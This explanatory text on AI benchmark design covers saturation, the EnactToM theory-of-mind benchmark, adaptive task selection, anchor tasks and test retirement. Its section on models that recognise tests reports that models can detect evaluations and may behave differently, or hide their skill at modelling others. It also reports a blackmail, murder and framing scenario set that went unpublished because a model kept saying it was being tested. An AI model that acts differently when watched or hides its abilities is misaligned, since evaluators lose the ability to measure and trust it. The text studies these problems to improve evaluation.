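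Akhtar and colleagues also found that larger benchmarks were less saturated, and they recommend larger test sets. This finding follows partly from the saturation formula, which includes the number of questions. The advice is still sound because a test with more independent questions can detect smaller differences between models.

Despite its name, the index doesn't show whether a test is saturated or too hard. It equals 1 whether five models all score 100% or all score 0%. Making a test harder to stay ahead of the models can therefore also make it uninformative.

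### Household tasks built from failures

In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid saturation by generating new tasks from the ones that current models fail. Each task places two to four agents in a simulated 3D house. Every agent is barred from some rooms, can send only a few messages and has private information, which the paper calls secrets.

In one task, a picture frame has to go on a certain kitchen cabinet. The first agent knows that it is cabinet 43 but can't enter the kitchen. The second knows where the frame is, guesses that it belongs on cabinet 40, and tells the third agent to put it there. The third agent does so on turn 10. The first agent doesn't mention cabinet 43 until turn 16, when it is too late to move the frame.

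The goals are written in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, with an added symbol K for knowledge. A goal might require that the bowl is on the table and that agent 0 knows that agent 1 knows this. The K symbols can be nested up to three levels deep in this benchmark, and software can count the levels. It can also translate the goal into an ordinary planning problem and search for a sequence of actions and messages that achieves the goal.

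A language model writes each task's formal goal first, then the description and the secrets. Two other language models grade each task on eight criteria, one of which is that the secrets must not tell the agents how to coordinate. When Juneja and colleagues relaxed this rule, the average pass rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%, because the agents could just follow instructions.

Next, the agents attempt the task in a trial run where each of them sees all the secrets. If they still fail, the difficulty must come from something like finding or moving objects, and the task is rejected. Without this check, 51% of the generated tasks would have been unsolvable even with full information. The whole process cost about $9.70 per task in the final benchmark.

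To make the tasks harder, Juneja and colleagues gave the task writer examples that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet or DeepSeek v3.2 had failed. These made up 80% of the examples for the standard split and 90% for the hard split.

The benchmark measures both functional and literal theory of mind. A run succeeds if the physical part of the goal is true at the end. Each agent then answers questions about what the others know. The table shows success rates averaged over three runs per task. Models marked with an asterisk have missing runs, which Juneja and colleagues counted as failures.

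| Model | Standard: tasks | Standard: belief questions | Hard: tasks | Hard: belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| Kimi K2.5* | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini* | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2* | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |

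No model passed all three runs of any hard task, although the models averaged 45% on the belief questions. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can often state what their partners know but can't reliably use it. They read 40 failed runs and attributed 37 to poor coordination, such as withholding a fact that a partner needed or sending one of a limited number of messages to the wrong agent.

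### What the zero on the hard split means

The headline compares two different measures. Passing all three runs is much harder than passing one. A model with an independent 5% chance of passing each run would pass all three on one task in 8,000. Average success rates on hard tasks are a fairer comparison, and the gap is still large, at about 5% for acting and 45% for belief questions.

The number of tasks is also smaller than it seems. Juneja and colleagues describe two splits of 150 tasks each, but every model's pass rate is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests 40 tasks per split. The separate figures for tasks with and without private side goals fit 18 and 22 tasks. A model that passes none of 40 tasks could still have a true pass rate of up to about 7%, compared with about 2% if it passed none of 150.

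Low scores are partly a result of how tasks are selected. According to the paper's appendix, a new task is accepted only if the target model fails it when the secrets are private and passes it when they are revealed. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of passing each task in one half of those generated and a 10% chance for each task in the other half, for an average of 45%. If we keep only the tasks it fails on one attempt, its average on a second attempt will be about 23%, although neither the model nor the task generator has changed.

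This can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini Pro's success rate fell from 39.2% to 6.7% even though it was not one of the three models whose failures served as examples. When one model fails a task, others evidently tend to fail it too.

All seven models answered the belief questions better on the hard split than on the standard split, and Gemini Pro's score rose from 27.5% to 63.3%. The two splits must therefore differ in more than difficulty, perhaps in what the questions are about. On the standard split, both Gemini models were better at completing tasks than at answering belief questions, which is the reverse of the headline finding that models can report beliefs but not act on them. That finding therefore depends on the choice of tasks.

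Asking some of the belief questions just before an important decision would show whether the agent had the information in time to use it. If all the questions come at the end, an agent may correctly report something it learned from a late message, when it can no longer act on it.

The trial run with all secrets revealed rules out many irrelevant causes of failure, and scoring actions and beliefs on the same tasks is better than comparing separate benchmarks. But all seven models tie on the main measure in the hard split. Newer models have since replaced them, and scores may spread out again.

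### Choosing which tasks to add

Selecting tasks that models fail pushes scores towards zero, where they carry little information. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) instead looks for tasks that a model passes about half the time. In the model of question difficulty from the previous section, a task provides p(1 − p) information about ability, where p is the probability of passing. This is 0.25 at 50% and 0.0475 at 5%, so one task at 50% provides about as much information as five tasks at 5%.

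Wang and colleagues start with tasks that nine reference models have each attempted 40 times, and keep a task if at least one model passes it between 20% and 80% of the time. When a new model is too strong or too weak for these tasks, a search program creates others that the new model passes about half the time. The reference models then attempt the new tasks to measure their difficulty. This will stop working if the new model is far stronger than the reference models, because the difficulty of a task that all nine always fail can't be measured, so the reference group needs stronger models from time to time.

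A task generator also makes leaked answers less useful, because it can produce fresh tasks with known answers. For a test of agent models, the generator could train new agents from different random seeds or write programs with new quirks. But fresh tasks are not necessarily informative. In one batch of 52 new software tasks from *Benchmark Factory* (2026), only three separated one pair of models and only seven separated another.

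Keeping the test private protects it from direct copying. Akhtar and colleagues found no difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, so they could easily have missed a real difference. Privacy also prevents outsiders from checking the answer key. A reasonable compromise is to publish the generator and some examples and keep the scored agents secret until the next version replaces them.

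Each new version should become harder in one named way, so that a drop in the scores has a clear meaning. A test of agent models could vary:

- **Skill mix:** replace an expert and a beginner with two agents of equal skill, so that only their habits tell them apart.
- **Hidden information:** let the target agent see less of its environment, so that the evaluated model has to track what the agent knows.
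- **Depth of reasoning:** have the target agent predict another agent, which may in turn predict it.
- **Changing policies:** let the target agent switch habits during the history, so that old evidence can mislead.

A question written to require higher-order reasoning about beliefs isn't always harder. You et al. showed this with fourth-order belief questions that could be answered with first-order reasoning. The researcher should check that simpler reasoning gives a different answer from the correct one.

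The ceiling may also change with each version. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of switching between two habits before each step. In a state where the habits lead to different actions, even an observer who knows which habit the agent last followed can predict the action correctly only 90% of the time, so the researcher should lower the ceiling for such states from 100% to 90%.

### Linking two versions with anchor tasks

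*Anchor tasks* are tasks that stay the same in every version of the test. Suppose version 1 has 100 tasks, and version 2 keeps 30 of them as anchors and adds 70 harder ones. An old model, A, took only version 1, and a new model, B, took only version 2.

| Model | Anchors | New tasks | Whole version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on version 1 | 60% | not taken | 60% |
| B on version 2 | 80% | 50% | 59% |
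| A on version 2 (estimated) | 60% | 27% | 37% |

The overall scores of 60% and 59% suggest no progress, but B did much better on the anchors. To estimate how A would do on version 2, we can rewrite the model of question difficulty as

ability − difficulty = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. For simplicity, suppose that all the anchors are equally difficult, and so are all the new tasks. B's odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4 on the anchors and 0.5/0.5 = 1 on the new tasks, so the extra difficulty divides the odds by 4. A's odds on the anchors are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so its odds on the new tasks should be 1.5/4 = 0.375, which is a success rate of 27%. Its estimated score on version 2 is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 27%, or 37%, compared with B's 59%.

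Thirty anchors are too few to estimate A's success rate on the new tasks precisely. The 95% interval runs from about 10% to 57%. With 300 anchors and the same 70 new tasks, it would run from about 17% to 40%.

A leak would also distort the link. If B would have scored only 70% on the anchors without having seen some of them in training, the correct estimate for A on the new tasks would be 39% instead of 27%, and the leak would have exaggerated the progress. The researcher can check for a leak by generating fresh tasks with the settings that produced the anchors. If new models do much better on the old anchors than on the fresh tasks, the anchors have probably leaked.

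The calculation assumes that a change in difficulty affects all models equally. Stanford CRFM's *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (2025) offers some support, since a simple statistical model with this assumption predicted held-out answers fairly well for 183 language models on 22 datasets. But a revision can also stretch the scale, widening the measured gaps between models. Costa's *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) compares the results of seven models that took both the old and new versions of a test by the research organisation METR. The test estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. If one model could handle tasks twice as long as another could on the old version, the ratio on the new version was typically about 2.3. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a stretch of 10% would take roughly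 23 to 31 models tested on both versions.

More elaborate methods allow questions to differ in more than difficulty, but they need a lot of data. In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues keep the estimated properties of old anchors fixed while adding new datasets. With 100 anchors per dataset, they predicted full scores to within two to three percentage points. But on one of their two collections of benchmarks, the results were unstable with 25 reference models and became reliable at about 100, and few tests of agent models will have results from that many. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) also found in simulations that such methods can rank models unreliably when there are few models or their abilities are clustered.

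Habba and colleagues also found that anchors should cover the whole range of difficulty. Choosing only the questions that best separated the reference models gave much larger errors.

When an old model is still available, running it on the new version of the test is safer than estimating its score. *["LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target]* recommends running the same models on both versions, with paired tasks where possible.

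According to that 2026 paper, such runs can also reveal models that swap ranks between versions. Open-weight models are the best choice for these runs because their developers can't withdraw them.

### Models that recognise a test

A score also becomes less informative if models notice that they are being tested and behave differently. Current models are fairly good at recognizing tests when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance, and the newest model from each of three major developers did better than its predecessors. However, a model might not consider the question during an ordinary task, when nobody asks.

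Models rarely mention being tested unless asked. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) could partly separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of six open-weight models. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to a test of honesty showed no sign of awareness. Searching the answers for remarks about being tested would therefore miss most cases in which a model recognises a test.

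Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which shifting models' internal sense of being tested changed safety-relevant behaviour, in different directions for different models. It also cites a 2026 study in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, reports that detecting a test and behaving differently can diverge substantially. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

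Most of this evidence concerns safety rather than ability. In one case where test-specific shortcuts affected an ability score, the effect was small. Anthropic lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, from 86.81% to 86.57% after discovering 11 more unintended solutions. When Anthropic reran those problems with the leaks removed, the model still solved eight.

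A model that recognises a test of agent modelling could score higher or lower as a result. If it recognises a false-belief story, it may give the expected answer without following the events. If every question concerns a state where the two agents would act differently, a model may learn to predict the surprising action. Requiring correct answers after both agents' histories guards against this, because always choosing the surprising action gets one of them wrong. A model could also hide its skill at modelling others, since that skill is useful for deception. It could also treat a scripted partner differently from a real one.

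To measure how presenting tasks as a benchmark affects a model's score, a researcher can also present the same tasks as ordinary requests, for example from an engineer who wants to know what a robot will do next. Suppose that, out of 200 tasks, the model gets 14 right only in the ordinary version and four right only in the benchmark version. Its score is then five percentage points lower on the benchmark version, with a standard error of about two points, so the effect is probably real.

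### When to retire a test

It is best to decide on the conditions for retirement before the first results come in, when nobody yet has a favourite model to protect. The right response depends on why the test has stopped working:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The best models are indistinguishable and close to the ceiling | Stop using the test for rankings |
| The best models are indistinguishable but far below the ceiling | Keep it, and add tasks of intermediate difficulty |
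| Models do much better on old tasks than on fresh ones of the same kind | Replace the old tasks and re-estimate the link |
| A simple rule, or a model without the agent's history, matches the best scores | Withdraw claims about agent models and redesign the questions |
| Presenting the tasks as a test clearly changes the scores | Report both scores, or withdraw the test if the difference is large |

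Anthropic did not publish full results from a set of blackmail, murder and framing scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often said that it was being tested (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic did not trust the model's behaviour to represent what it would do in a real situation. The set consisted of many variants of only three scenarios, which probably made it easier to recognise.

Juneja and colleagues recommend keeping retired tasks for historical comparison and for checking that new models haven't lost an ability. Akhtar and colleagues point out that scores at the ceiling may mean that models have mastered the task. For a test of agent models, that conclusion requires high scores on unfamiliar agents in states where those agents' habits differ.
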